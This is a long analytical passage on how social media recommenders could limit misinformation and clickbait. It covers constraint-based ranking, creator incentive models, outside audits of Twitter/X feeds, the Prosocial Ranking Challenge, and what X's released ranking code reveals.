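Here t indexes each time someone opens the feed, and uₜ is the engagement or long-term value the platform expects from what it shows. The expected number of views of false content is fₜ, and λ is the penalty for each view. A post with a 20% chance of being false, in a position that half of users look at, adds 0.1 to fₜ.

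Or the platform can set a limit, L, for a whole week or month:

maximise Σ uₜ, subject to Σ fₜ ≤ L

If the recommender applies a fixed penalty to false content, the amount shown can increase when a popular rumour appears, because more false posts get enough engagement to outweigh the penalty. If it limits the total amount of false content instead, the total stays the same and the penalty has to rise to keep it there.

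Brantley, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints*, developed methods for meeting such limits. They write their constraints as minimum targets, such as a share of views for local musicians, but a maximum works the same way with the signs reversed. One of their examples is a cap on expected views of spam, using a filter that makes mistakes but whose probabilities are right on average. Because it may not be possible or worthwhile to meet a target at any cost, they replace the strict limit with a charge for going over it:

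maximise Σ uₜ − φ · max(0, Σ fₜ − L)

Views up to the limit cost nothing, and each one beyond it costs φ. The difficulty is that the platform must rank today's posts without knowing what people will want to see later in the month. One of the methods adjusts the price according to whether the platform is ahead of schedule or behind it. For a limit on false content, its simplest version is

λₜ = k · (views so far − L · t/T)

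where T is the number of occasions in the whole period and k sets how strongly the price reacts. The price can't fall below 0 or rise above φ.

Suppose the limit is one million views in 30 days, and the count reaches 400,000 after 10 days. An even pace would allow 333,000, so the platform is about 67,000 over. If k is 0.002 per thousand excess views, the penalty is about 0.133, which is multiplied by each post's chance of being false and subtracted from its ranking score. A rumour with a score of 0.120 and an 80% chance of being false drops to 0.013. A plain post with a score of 0.087 and a 2% chance of being false drops to 0.084, so it now ranks above the rumour. If the platform is below an even pace by day 20, the penalty is zero and the rumour ranks first again.

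Brantley and colleagues tested their methods on past data from Kuaishou and from television audiences. Gradually adjusting the weight on the target lost less engagement than a simpler method that treated every moment as the end of the period. On the television data, where the target concerned a late-night channel, a version that forecast the rest of the period did better still. A similar forecast might help a platform save part of its allowance for an election. But these tests raised the exposure of chosen videos and channels, and none limited false content. The researchers also assumed they knew how much each item counted towards the target, which is the hardest thing to establish for misinformation.

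This approach avoids much of the credit assignment problem. Brantley and colleagues argue that it is far easier to learn how total exposure to some kind of content affects a long-term outcome than to trace that outcome back through millions of separate rankings. A platform could also combine the two approaches, using long-term value for uₜ to discourage clickbait and a penalty or limit for falsehood.

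If false content helps retention, a system with better long-term credit may need a larger penalty to suppress it. In the app that shows one item a day, a penalty of 0.10 clicks per showing makes the false item worth the same as the solid one, at any discount factor γ. But if false stories please their readers so much that 96% come back each day instead of 95%, a system with γ = 1 needs a penalty of 0.14, while one that counts only the current click still needs 0.10.

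A platform-wide limit also does little for the people who see the most false content. The penalty for showing a false post is the same for every user, so the system loses the least engagement by removing false posts from the feeds of people who hardly care about them. Devoted readers have high predicted engagement, which can easily outweigh the penalty. A limit for each user would reduce the false content they see, but most exposure comes from sources that people have chosen to follow, so the platform would be overriding their choices more directly.

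### Who decides what is false?

Someone has to define fₜ for any of these formulas to work. A platform can largely let users judge whether what they clicked on was clickbait, but users may believe a false claim, so someone else has to judge whether it is true.

For several years, Meta left much of this to outside fact-checkers. It ended their work in the United States in April 2025 and replaced it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. The experiment in *Science Advances* relied on the old system of strikes, and according to the paper, such an intervention is no longer possible there. Notes reduce resharing once they appear, but they typically arrive after a post has gone viral. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board judged them inadequate as a substitute for fact-checking. A recommender trained on the notes would have the same problem, because a rumour would look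 like any other popular post during the hours when it spread fastest.

Politics can affect the decision when a company makes it itself. Before the 2020 election, Facebook employees developed a feature called "correct the record", which would have told people afterwards that they had interacted with false news. It might have let readers discover that a post had misled them, as they can with clickbait. According to two people familiar with the discussions, policy executives vetoed it because they feared that most notifications would go to people who had shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this area, disputed that account and said the tool hadn't worked as well as hoped.

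If one political side shares more false stories at a given time, even an accurate penalty will affect that side more, and its members will have reason to suspect bias. The company will find it hard to answer that suspicion if its publisher scores are secret. Surveys may look more neutral, but the company still chooses the questions.

Community Notes tries to avoid a central judge by favouring notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, and ranking can use the same idea. In a 2020 study of comments, Facebook found that content which engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than content which engaged only one side. Agreement across political lines is still an imperfect test of truth, since both sides can believe the same false health claim, and one side can reject an accurate report about its own candidate.

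## How would creators respond to a long-term objective?

A recommender can only choose from the posts that people make, and people tend to make more of whatever finds an audience. If a platform stopped sending traffic to teasers, a publisher that relied on them might write better articles, find another trick or close down.

The usual experiments can't measure how creators respond. Suppose a platform demotes teasers for a random 1% of users, who then see half as many. A publisher of teasers loses 0.5% of its traffic, which it probably won't notice. If it did rewrite its headlines, the control group would see the new ones too, so comparing the groups wouldn't reveal the improvement. Facebook's clickbait holdout had the same limitation. Publishers were writing for most users, whose feeds penalised clickbait, and people in the holdout saw posts from the same publishers. If the penalties discouraged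 clickbait, the holdout understated their benefit.

### A contest between creators

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators as competitors for a recommendation. Each makes one post and chooses its quality, q, and its level of gaming, g, which means tricks such as clickbait or outrage that raise engagement but make the post worse for the user. In a simple version of the model:

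engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + c·g

benefit to the user = q − g/t + a

Here c is between 0 and 1, so tricks are the easier way to raise engagement. The user's tolerance for tricks is t, and the value of a post that took no effort is a. The platform excludes posts whose benefit to the user is negative and shows the remaining post with the most engagement. The creator of that post earns 1.

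In equilibrium, when no creator can gain by changing plans, quality and gaming rise together, so the best-made posts also have the most sensational headlines. Creators start with tricks because tricks take little effort. Once the user is about to leave, a creator can add more tricks only by adding enough quality to make up for them. When t and a are both 1, a post needs no quality at a gaming level of g = 1, but it needs quality of q = 2 at g = 3.

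The table applies the model to two creators, with t and a still at 1. Each creator varies its effort at random, because the other could narrowly beat any fixed level.

| How the platform ranks | Cost of tricks, c | Average quality of the post shown | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
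| At random | Any | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | Any | 0.67 | 1.67 |

When tricks become more expensive, quality falls. Creators are competing for the same prize, so they spend about as much in total, but more of the money goes on tricks and less on quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as X does, because creators would then spend less on working out how to game the rankings. But in this example users do slightly better when tricks cost more, even though quality is lower, so publishing the formula could improve posts without benefiting users.

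Random ranking does better for users than engagement ranking because creators gain nothing from tricks. They also gain nothing from quality, so this result depends on users getting some value from effortless posts. If that value is zero or negative, users get no benefit from either kind of ranking. If users differ in their tolerance for tricks, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random ranking.

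Ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality if users vary enough, though not if they are all alike. When there are many groups with very different tolerances, each creator can realistically compete for only one of them. Creators then invest little because they can win only a small share of the audience.

The model also assumes that users know what a post is worth before they open it, but clickbait works because they don't. Immorlica and colleagues partly avoid this problem by suggesting that, for clickbait, a negative benefit could mean that the user leaves the platform rather than skips the post. Each creator in the model posts only once, so none has a reputation to protect.

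The evidence from real posts is weak. In a survey, 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets from their feeds by how angry the author seemed. Immorlica and colleagues used anger as a measure of gaming and the number of likes as a measure of quality, and found that the two had a correlation of 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. Likes are a form of engagement, though, so this may show only that angry tweets get more likes.

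In the model, if the platform could rank posts by their benefit to users, tricks would lower a post's rank, and the outcome would be the one in the last row of the table. If the platform learned only whether users stay, it would learn nothing new, because every post it shows is already just good enough to keep them.

### When the platform looks ahead

Facebook has already used forecasts of creators' behaviour in its feed ranking. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with an example of two creators and two viewers, in which each viewer sees one post in each of two periods. One creator stops after one post whatever happens, and the other posts again only if someone engages with their first post.

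Suppose viewers value the first creator's posts at 0.8 and the second's at 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A short-sighted system shows both viewers the better post, for a total of 1.6, and then has nothing to show in the second period. If it shows one viewer the weaker post instead, the first period brings 1.3, but the second creator posts again and both viewers benefit. This adds 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.9, for a total of 2.2.

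To find creators like the second one, Facebook showed the posts of a random 2% of creators to more of their followers. Compared with a control group, those creators received 26% more likes and 9% more comments, and posted 0.19% more. A model trained on the results identified a more responsive group, whose posting rose by 1.5% (±1.1 points). Facebook then scored every creator's responsiveness and used the scores in ranking.

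This is a kind of long-term credit, but it rewards creators for posting more, regardless of quality. A clickbait page that doubled its output whenever it got likes would score very well. Lada and colleagues suggest that the method could also account for quality, but they don't test this.

Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, study quality directly. In their model, creators post repeatedly, earn 1 each time the platform recommends them, and discount future earnings by a factor δ per period. The platform gradually learns whose posts are good. If effort p costs p², there are many periods to come and the platform rarely recommends at random, then

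effort ≤ η · δ / (1 − δ)

where η is the learning rate, or how strongly the platform reacts to each new post. With δ at 0.9, effort can be at most 0.09 when η is 0.01, and at most 0.009 when η is 0.001. Standard learning algorithms lower η over time to make their estimates steadier, so effort shrinks towards zero. A good post costs the creator something today and hardly changes how often the platform recommends them later.

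As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose that the platform permanently stop recommending any creator who makes even one post below a quality threshold. With ten equal creators, the highest threshold they would meet is just under 0.3. That much effort lowers a creator's payoff by 0.09 per period. Each creator gets a tenth of the recommendations, worth 0.1 per period, or 0.09 when discounted by one period. If the platform set a higher threshold, creators would stop trying, collect one last round of recommendations and accept the ban.

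The threshold has to be lower if the platform reacts late. If it takes d periods to act on a bad post, the same reasoning gives

highest threshold = √(δᵈ / 10)

If a period is a week, the threshold is 0.30 when the platform acts after one week, 0.26 after four weeks and 0.02 after a year. The effects of Pandora's ads took more than a year to level off. A platform that waited that long to confirm that a creator's clickbait drove users away would have almost no influence over creators who need income this month.

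Looking ahead can therefore raise quality if the platform recognises poor work quickly and creators have an audience they don't want to lose. Both conditions are hard to meet. The model assumes that the platform sees the true quality of every post and that a banned creator can't return under another name. In the model's last period, creators make no effort because they have nothing left to lose, and the same would apply to someone about to sell or abandon an account.

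*Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (Nguyen, 2025) finds that the best way to encourage quality with a fixed amount of attention is to guarantee new creators views during a short initial test that they must pass.

A short-sighted system can also lose good creators. In an example from *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), one creator has broad appeal, another serves a niche, and a third makes poor content that nobody prefers. Creators leave if too few people see their work, so the niche creator is likely to leave, even though one group of users likes that creator best. Guaranteeing every creator some exposure keeps the niche creator, but it also supports the poor one.

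### How creators have adapted

Facebook changed its rules on clickbait several times in the 2010s. In 2014 it began to measure how long people spent reading a link before returning to Facebook, according to International Business Times UK's *Facebook continues crackdown on clickbait by tweaking its News Feed formula*. In 2016 it added a system that recognised typical clickbait headlines and ranked repeat offenders lower. Poynter (2016) reported that Facebook lifted the penalty once a page stopped using such headlines. A further change improved the filter, which Nieman Lab said relied partly on lists of phrases such as "you won't believe what happens next".

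Facebook's repeated revisions suggest that publishers kept finding headlines that the filters missed, though Facebook may have just been improving a weak detector. The reading-time rule was based on what happened after the click, as a long-term system would be, but a publisher could have satisfied it by spreading one fact over a ten-page slideshow. Lifting the penalty gives publishers a reason to reform, which a permanent ban doesn't, but it also lets them go back to clickbait whenever that is worth a temporary loss of traffic.

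News outlets seem to adjust to what their audiences respond to. The Media Management and Transformation Centre (2021), part of a Swedish business school, summarises a study that found outlets got more clicks, likes and shares by posting more clickbait, until it reached 21% of their posts on Facebook or 6% on Twitter. Beyond that, interactions fell. Outlets kept experimenting to find the limit and copied one another. Even without a long-term objective, then, outlets lose interactions if they post too much clickbait, but those below the limit have a reason to post more. A recommender that also counted lost visits would probably lower the limit.

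Ranking changes can also wipe out most of the value of a business built on gaming the rankings. Demand Media filled Google's search results with low-quality articles and was worth $1.8 billion soon after its shares began trading in 2011. Google then pushed such articles down its results, and the shares eventually lost 92% of their value, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Google designed this change by hand to target a recognisable kind of content, much as Facebook did with its penalties.

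YouTube's switch from views to watch time in 2012 might have been the best test of how creators respond to a longer horizon, but YouTube published figures about viewers, not about what creators made. In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, creators respond to watch time with the same mixture of effort and gaming as they do to clicks. They can add more worthwhile material, or make videos "moreish", so that people keep watching after they stop enjoying them. The later complaint that watch time rewarded outlandish videos fits the second response.

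Politicians appear to respond less to engagement. *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) analysed more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates for the US Congress in 2020 and 2022. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and impeachment got much more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. Yet candidates mostly wrote about the issues that voters cared about, and those who gained the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them. This was partly because repeated divisive tweets brought smaller and smaller gains. Candidates also need votes, so they have a reason to hold back that clickbait publishers don't have. The study covers only the choice of subject, so candidates may still have adjusted their tone or accuracy.

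For ordinary users, likes are a social reward. Ceylan and Wood cite research showing that teenagers and young adults often delete posts that don't get enough positive reactions. In an article by the Pulitzer Center, Ceylan argues that these rewards have taught people to share surprising and emotional posts, which resemble false information. The experiments with a "Trust" button also suggest that feedback changes what people share. In Facebook's experiment, however, 26% more likes led to only 0.19% more posts, so feedback may change what people post much more than how often they post.

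### When content costs almost nothing to make

AI tools have made videos and articles much cheaper to produce. *After One-Click Video* (2026) argues that high production costs used to reduce the filtering a platform had to do, because few people were willing and able to make a video. Without that barrier, the platform has to find the good videos by showing new ones to users, whose attention doesn't grow with the number of videos.

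If a platform has a billion views a day and needs 100 trial views to judge each new video, a million new videos a day would use 10% of its views. If AI raised production tenfold, the trials would use all of them. In the paper's one-year simulation of a free platform, the platform stayed stable at the old level of production. With AI-assisted production, users and advertising revenue declined while costs rose.

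Two other theoretical papers reach similarly pessimistic results. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), once everyone has access to the same AI tool, no creator strictly prefers to work by hand. In *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026), AI tools draw on good work that others have published, so a creator can put in less effort and still produce something acceptable. All three papers describe what could happen under their assumptions, and none measures how much AI-generated content is in real feeds or how good it is.

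Cheap production would be a particular problem for a recommender that relied on long-term outcomes. A hundred trial views are too few to tell whether a video brings people back next month, though they may be enough to tell whether people finish it. The platform would have to judge accounts by their records instead, and a spammer with AI tools can abandon an account with a bad record and fill a new one with videos overnight. A ban from recommendations, as in the model by Hu and colleagues, deters only people who would find it hard to start again.

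### Do feeds select for misinformation?

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking rewards some messages, shows people what spreads, and gradually changes what is available for anyone to see. Clementson calls this a "selection environment". Researchers usually study whether feeds change their users' beliefs.

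Selection can change the mix of posts even if nobody deliberately changes what they write. Suppose 10% of posts come from sensational accounts, which get more attention and therefore increase their output by 2% a month, while other accounts' output stays the same. After three months, sensational accounts would produce 10.5% of posts, a change hardly anyone would notice, but after three years they would produce 18%.

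Clementson cites two experiments on viewers. In the 2020 study by Guess and colleagues, changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. In the other, from 2026, X's algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological feed. Under the supply argument, a null result for viewers doesn't prove that ranking is harmless, because both groups in such an experiment see posts from the same supply. For the same reason, neither experiment is evidence that the supply has changed.

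In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the 2020 study did not account for Facebook's emergency election measures, so its findings may not apply to ordinary ranking.

The argument holds only if false posts earn more attention than accurate ones, the people who post respond to that attention, and their response is large enough to change the overall mix of posts. How news outlets behave supports the second condition for clickbait, but how congressional candidates behave gives reason to doubt it. Nobody in this debate has measured the third condition for misinformation. Even if the supply has become worse, the surveys that Garrett analysed suggest that the effect on beliefs may be small.

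A better test would randomise creators instead of viewers, as Facebook did when it boosted 2% of creators. A platform could rank some creators' posts by a long-term score for every viewer, rank the rest as before, and compare what the two groups post a year later. Creators would still copy successful rivals in the other group, so the test would probably understate the effect. Comparing whole countries or languages would reduce the copying but leave few groups to compare.

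### Gaming a long-term reward

A long-term objective would shift rewards from tricks that win only a click to tricks that win a return visit. For example, a cook could publish a five-step recipe in a single post, which would satisfy people at once but might give them no reason to open the app the next day. Posting one step a day would bring them back four times, although they would have preferred the whole recipe on the first day. A recommender that credits return visits would favour the daily posts.

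Creators could also earn credit for visits they didn't cause. If the platform calculated scores from ordinary visit records, a publisher could raise its score by attracting devoted users, who would come back anyway, without improving its articles. Scores based on randomised experiments would be much harder to manipulate this way, but platforms can't run such experiments for every creator.

Short-term stand-ins for retention are easier to exploit. In X's August 2026 formula, the predicted chance that a viewer copies a post's link has a weight of 20. A creator who persuades one more viewer in 200 to copy the link, perhaps by warning that the post will soon disappear, gains 0.1 points once the model has learned to predict the extra copying. That would nearly double the teaser's score of 0.114 in the earlier example. Requests to save a post or comment on it would work the same way.

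A single creator has little reason to make the platform more worth visiting. Someone who sees 2,100 posts in a month may see only a few by any one creator, so if that person comes back more often, all the other creators share the benefit. Creators have a stronger reason to keep their own audience's trust when the system credits each of them with repeat encounters, as Kuaishou's system for pairs of users and authors does. This approach works well against publishers whose readers feel cheated.

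A long-term objective works badly against a publisher whose readers believe its false stories. A reporter has to wait for something to happen, while someone who invents a conspiracy can add a new instalment every day at almost no cost, and believers will come back to read it.

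## What have field experiments and outside audits of feeds found?

Most of the evidence on clickbait and return visits comes from the platforms, which choose what to publish. Outside researchers have also studied feeds, some by recording what people see and others by changing it. Their results help show whether engagement ranking favours content that people don't want, and whether showing people something better makes them use a platform less.

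### How outsiders study a feed

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create fake accounts, program each one to behave in a certain way, and record what the platform recommends. If two accounts differ only because one clicks on every teaser, a lasting difference between their feeds probably comes from those clicks. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites one such audit, which found a right-leaning bias in the feeds of new accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election. Because the accounts' behavior is programmed, this method can show what a recommender gives to people who click on bait, but not whether the bait makes them stop using the platform.

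Other researchers ask users to donate data, often by installing a browser extension that records their feeds. This captures what a recommender shows to people with real histories and tastes. To work out how ranking changed the feed, the researchers also need a baseline, such as the newest posts from the accounts each person follows. The volunteers may not be typical users, and their records alone can't show how a different feed would have affected them.

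An extension can also change the feed by reordering posts before they appear. Researchers can randomly assign people different rankings and measure the effects without the company's permission. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test of this kind, which lasted six months. However, these extensions work only in desktop browsers, and most social media use is on phones.

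None of these methods shows why a recommender favours something. Published code can help explain this, but researchers have rarely had any to study. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits. Only one of the audits, a study of mobile news apps, inspected source code.

### What Twitter's ranking favoured

In February 2023, a team led by Smitha Milli studied the feeds of 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, the team collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the first ten from a chronological feed. They then showed the user these tweets in random order and asked questions about each one, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

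The ranked tweets were angrier and more partisan. Among political tweets, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%.

Overall, people wanted Twitter's ranked tweets slightly more than chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The overall gain is tiny compared with the ranking's effect on how many posts people saw each day, so the ranking was evidently much better at holding attention than at finding tweets people said they wanted.

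Milli's team also simulated a feed based on people's answers. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets a person rated as 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten with the highest scores. The simulated feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed. However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and people still saw about as much hostility towards that side.

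The researchers avoided this problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. Ties were common because there were only three possible scores. The resulting feed satisfied people's stated preferences equally well, with much less divisive content and no stronger echo chamber. A platform might therefore be able to improve quality with little loss of user satisfaction by choosing among posts that people like about equally.

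The simulation had very few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected about half of them. The researchers also didn't check whether tweets were true or whether linked pages matched their descriptions, so a false story that pleased its reader would have scored 1.

### Replies and ragebait

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a system that learns from people's behaviour shows them posts they don't want partly because people reply to posts in order to argue.

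In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 X users in the United States and asked how important 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature, were to them. A language model labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then compared the posts in users' "For You" feeds with all the available posts from the accounts they followed, to see which values the ranking promoted.

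They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if they are in opposite orders and 0 if they are unrelated. People's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values common in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted. People therefore tended to follow accounts that shared their values, but the ranking weakly favoured posts that expressed other values.

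The researchers also compared people's values with those in the posts they responded to:

| Posts that | Correlation with Democrats' values | Correlation with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| X's ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| The person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| The person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched people's values, but replies did not. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues therefore hypothesize a feedback loop in which people argue with posts that offend them, the system treats their replies as a sign of interest, and it shows them more such posts.

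The evidence for the loop is limited. The engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of all actions were replies, which would be about 65. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. People may also enjoy posts that clash with their values. For example, someone who cares little about tradition may still enjoy a post about a village festival. In a second study, the ranking aligned slightly with Republicans' values (0.04) and again conflicted with Democrats' (−0.20).

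If the loop is real, rewarding return visits may not break it. Replies take more effort than likes, so a platform that wanted to retain users would have a reason to weight them heavily. An argument under an infuriating post can also bring people back to the app several times in one evening to see who has answered. A system that credited those visits to the post would keep showing posts like it, unless it could detect that the arguments eventually drove people away.

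X has since tried a simpler remedy. In July 2026, it raised the weight on replies to friends' posts. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study the next month, as 404 Media reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier wrote that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger, and that the change had cut it by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data or definition to support the figure.

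Bier called the change a "15x boost", but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other, which makes it four times as large. Suppose the viewer has a 1% chance of replying to a friend's post and a 3% chance of replying to a stranger's infuriating post. Counting only replies, the friend's post used to score 0.05 and the stranger's 0.11, after X's usual reduction for accounts the viewer doesn't follow. With the new weight, the friend's post scores 0.20 and ranks first.

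The change doesn't lower the stranger's score, so it should help less when people's friends seldom post. But once X's engineers knew which prediction was causing trouble, they made the change by adjusting one number in a short-term formula, without needing a model that could trace long-term outcomes.

### Letting people choose the values

Some researchers have built feeds that rank posts by values people choose. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), the order of posts in these feeds did not correlate with their order in the participants' engagement-ranked feeds.

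Even if rankings by engagement and by people's chosen values are unrelated, a platform with thousands of candidates for each feed can still find some posts that do well on both. Out of 2,000 posts, about 500 will be in the top half of both rankings, and about 20 will be in the top tenth of both. The choice would be much harder if the two rankings were opposites.

People may also want qualities in a feed that depend on the whole mix of posts. Young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished between posts that draw engagement and posts that belong in an ideal feed. They judged the feed as a whole, by its balance and range of perspectives. Scoring each post's retentiveness separately would miss these qualities unless the system also considered what else the person saw.

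Ranking by chosen values could also narrow what people see, much as the simulated Twitter feed did. In *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (Stanford HAI, 2026), Epstein said the team's own re-ranking extension could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes.

### Five alternative feeds for six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether changing social media feeds could reduce hostility between political parties. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people in the United States used a browser extension that could alter their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. When they opened one of these sites, the extension sent the first 30 to 50 posts or comments to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add items. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

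Stray and colleagues chose three of the five alternative rankings through a peer-reviewed competition and picked the other two themselves. Their main political measure was affective polarisation, how much better people feel about their own party than about the other.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations | Time on X | Time on Facebook and Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
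| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Down, not significant | Up | Down |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 | Up | Down |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of the parties | Down, not significant | Up | Down |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both sides to value | Down, not significant | Down | No significant change |
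| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views | −0.044 | Up | Down |

The columns for time show the direction of each estimate, and not every change was statistically significant.

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties on a 100-point scale narrowed by 1.5 points, about as much as it has typically widened in two and a half years. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

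The effect is small and is one of ten main outcomes that the researchers had planned to test, so chance could have produced it. All five estimates are in the same direction, which is some reassurance, but they share a control group, and an unusual control group could make all five look effective. An earlier experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and others gives more independent support. According to Stray and colleagues, that team used an extension to demote polarising posts on X for ten days, which narrowed the gap by 2.1 points.

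Stray and colleagues expect that platforms could achieve more, because platforms can change feeds on phones and creators would respond to a change that affected everyone.

The rankings had no significant effect on what people knew about the news, even when up to 15% of the feed came from credible news sources. Removing untrustworthy sources in the 2020 experiment had no measurable effect on people's knowledge either. Changing a minority of the posts in a feed for a few months seems to have little effect on what people know.

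### Does better content reduce use?

The full title of Stray and colleagues' paper describes the result as reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which is only partly right. On average, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook, 12 fewer on Reddit and 19 more on X. Someone who used all three would spend about 15 fewer seconds a day on them in total.

The gain on X is still surprising, because if X's own ranking had already maximized the time people spent on the site, any alternative should have reduced it. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms don't always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business.

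But the result doesn't prove that X could have earned more with a different ranking. The extension measured time only on computers, and X's earnings also depend on phone use, advertising and subscriptions. The experiment changed all three feeds at once, so people who liked the new Facebook less may have moved some of their time to X. If X alone had changed its ranking, it might not have gained anything.

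Toxic posts seem to get more engagement than other posts. Stray and colleagues cite research that found this for political content on TikTok during the 2024 US election. As causal evidence that toxic content increases engagement, they cite a field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others that hid such content. A platform that hid these posts should therefore expect to lose some engagement.

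This seems to conflict with the result on X, where a ranking that demoted toxic posts appeared to increase the time people spent. Two differences might explain this. That ranking also promoted constructive posts, which gave people something better in place of the toxic ones, while hiding toxic posts only removes content. Engagement and time spent can also move in opposite directions. Someone might post five angry replies and leave, or spend half an hour reading friendly posts without responding. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and Mateusz Stalinski, who co-authored the earlier experiment, also worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, so the two results don't come from rival teams with different methods.

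Rankings that kept people on X longer didn't always improve their experience of social media. Stray and colleagues combined four survey questions about people's recent experiences on social media into an index. Across all five rankings, the index was 0.038 standard deviations worse than in the control group. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings accounted for most of that decline, even though both appeared to increase time on X. The researchers suspect that negative news upset people, or that the new posts displaced ones from accounts people had chosen to follow. Training a recommender on the survey instead of time on X would have led it to avoid both rankings rather than favour them.

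The worse experiences might eventually have made people visit less, but the main results concern active time, not return visits. About 98% of any effect on use should appear within six months, based on the pace estimated earlier for ranking changes. The effect of Pandora's ads took longer to appear, however.

Some effects may also outlast the feed that caused them. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that in the 2026 experiment on X's algorithmic feed mentioned earlier, people's opinions shifted in a conservative direction, and the shift remained after they went back to a chronological feed. A recommender trained only on outcomes from the current session would miss such effects, whether good or bad.

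### What X's code reveals about its goals

Reading X's published code is a more direct way to find out what a platform rewards. Bekavac and Mayer examined the version X released in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished "For You" feed and traced each decision back through the code to the data or model that produced it.

In 13 places, the release was missing something the running system needed. The most important omission was the values of the 30 ranking weights, which were all set to zero in the published code. Readers could see that the system predicted likes, replies and other reactions, but not how much each one counted in the ranking.

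They could also easily have drawn false conclusions, because the release contained old code that the current system no longer used, including 36 references to missing settings that looked like further gaps. The 2023 version multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 those boosts no longer ran, but the ranking model still used the checkmark as an input, and the code doesn't show how much it mattered.

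The checkmark shows that a platform can use ranking to sell subscriptions as well as to hold attention. A platform could override the choices of a recommender trained on long-term outcomes in the same way.

The 2025 code could also attach to each post 13 labels and other details produced by X's language model Grok. They include "spam", "slop" and "low quality", but none of the names refers to clickbait or false claims. "Low quality" might cover either, but X didn't publish its definition. Bekavac and Mayer warn against guessing what a label covers from its name, and mention a "safety blocklist" used by Meta's AI agent Muse that included the websites of *The New York Times* and the BBC.

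In August 2026, X released much more, including the weights. TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, reported that the published code had grown to roughly 10 to 15 times its previous size. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. This code is in a separate repository that X began publishing in January 2026, so Bekavac and Mayer's count of 13 gaps doesn't apply to it.

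The new weights suggest that X's feed optimizes for short-term outcomes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* names many of the roughly sixty predictions, such as whether the viewer will like the post, reply, copy the link, follow the author or report the post. Each named prediction concerns an immediate response to the post or its author, and none concerns whether the viewer will open X the next day. This is strong evidence rather than proof, because the blog doesn't name every prediction.

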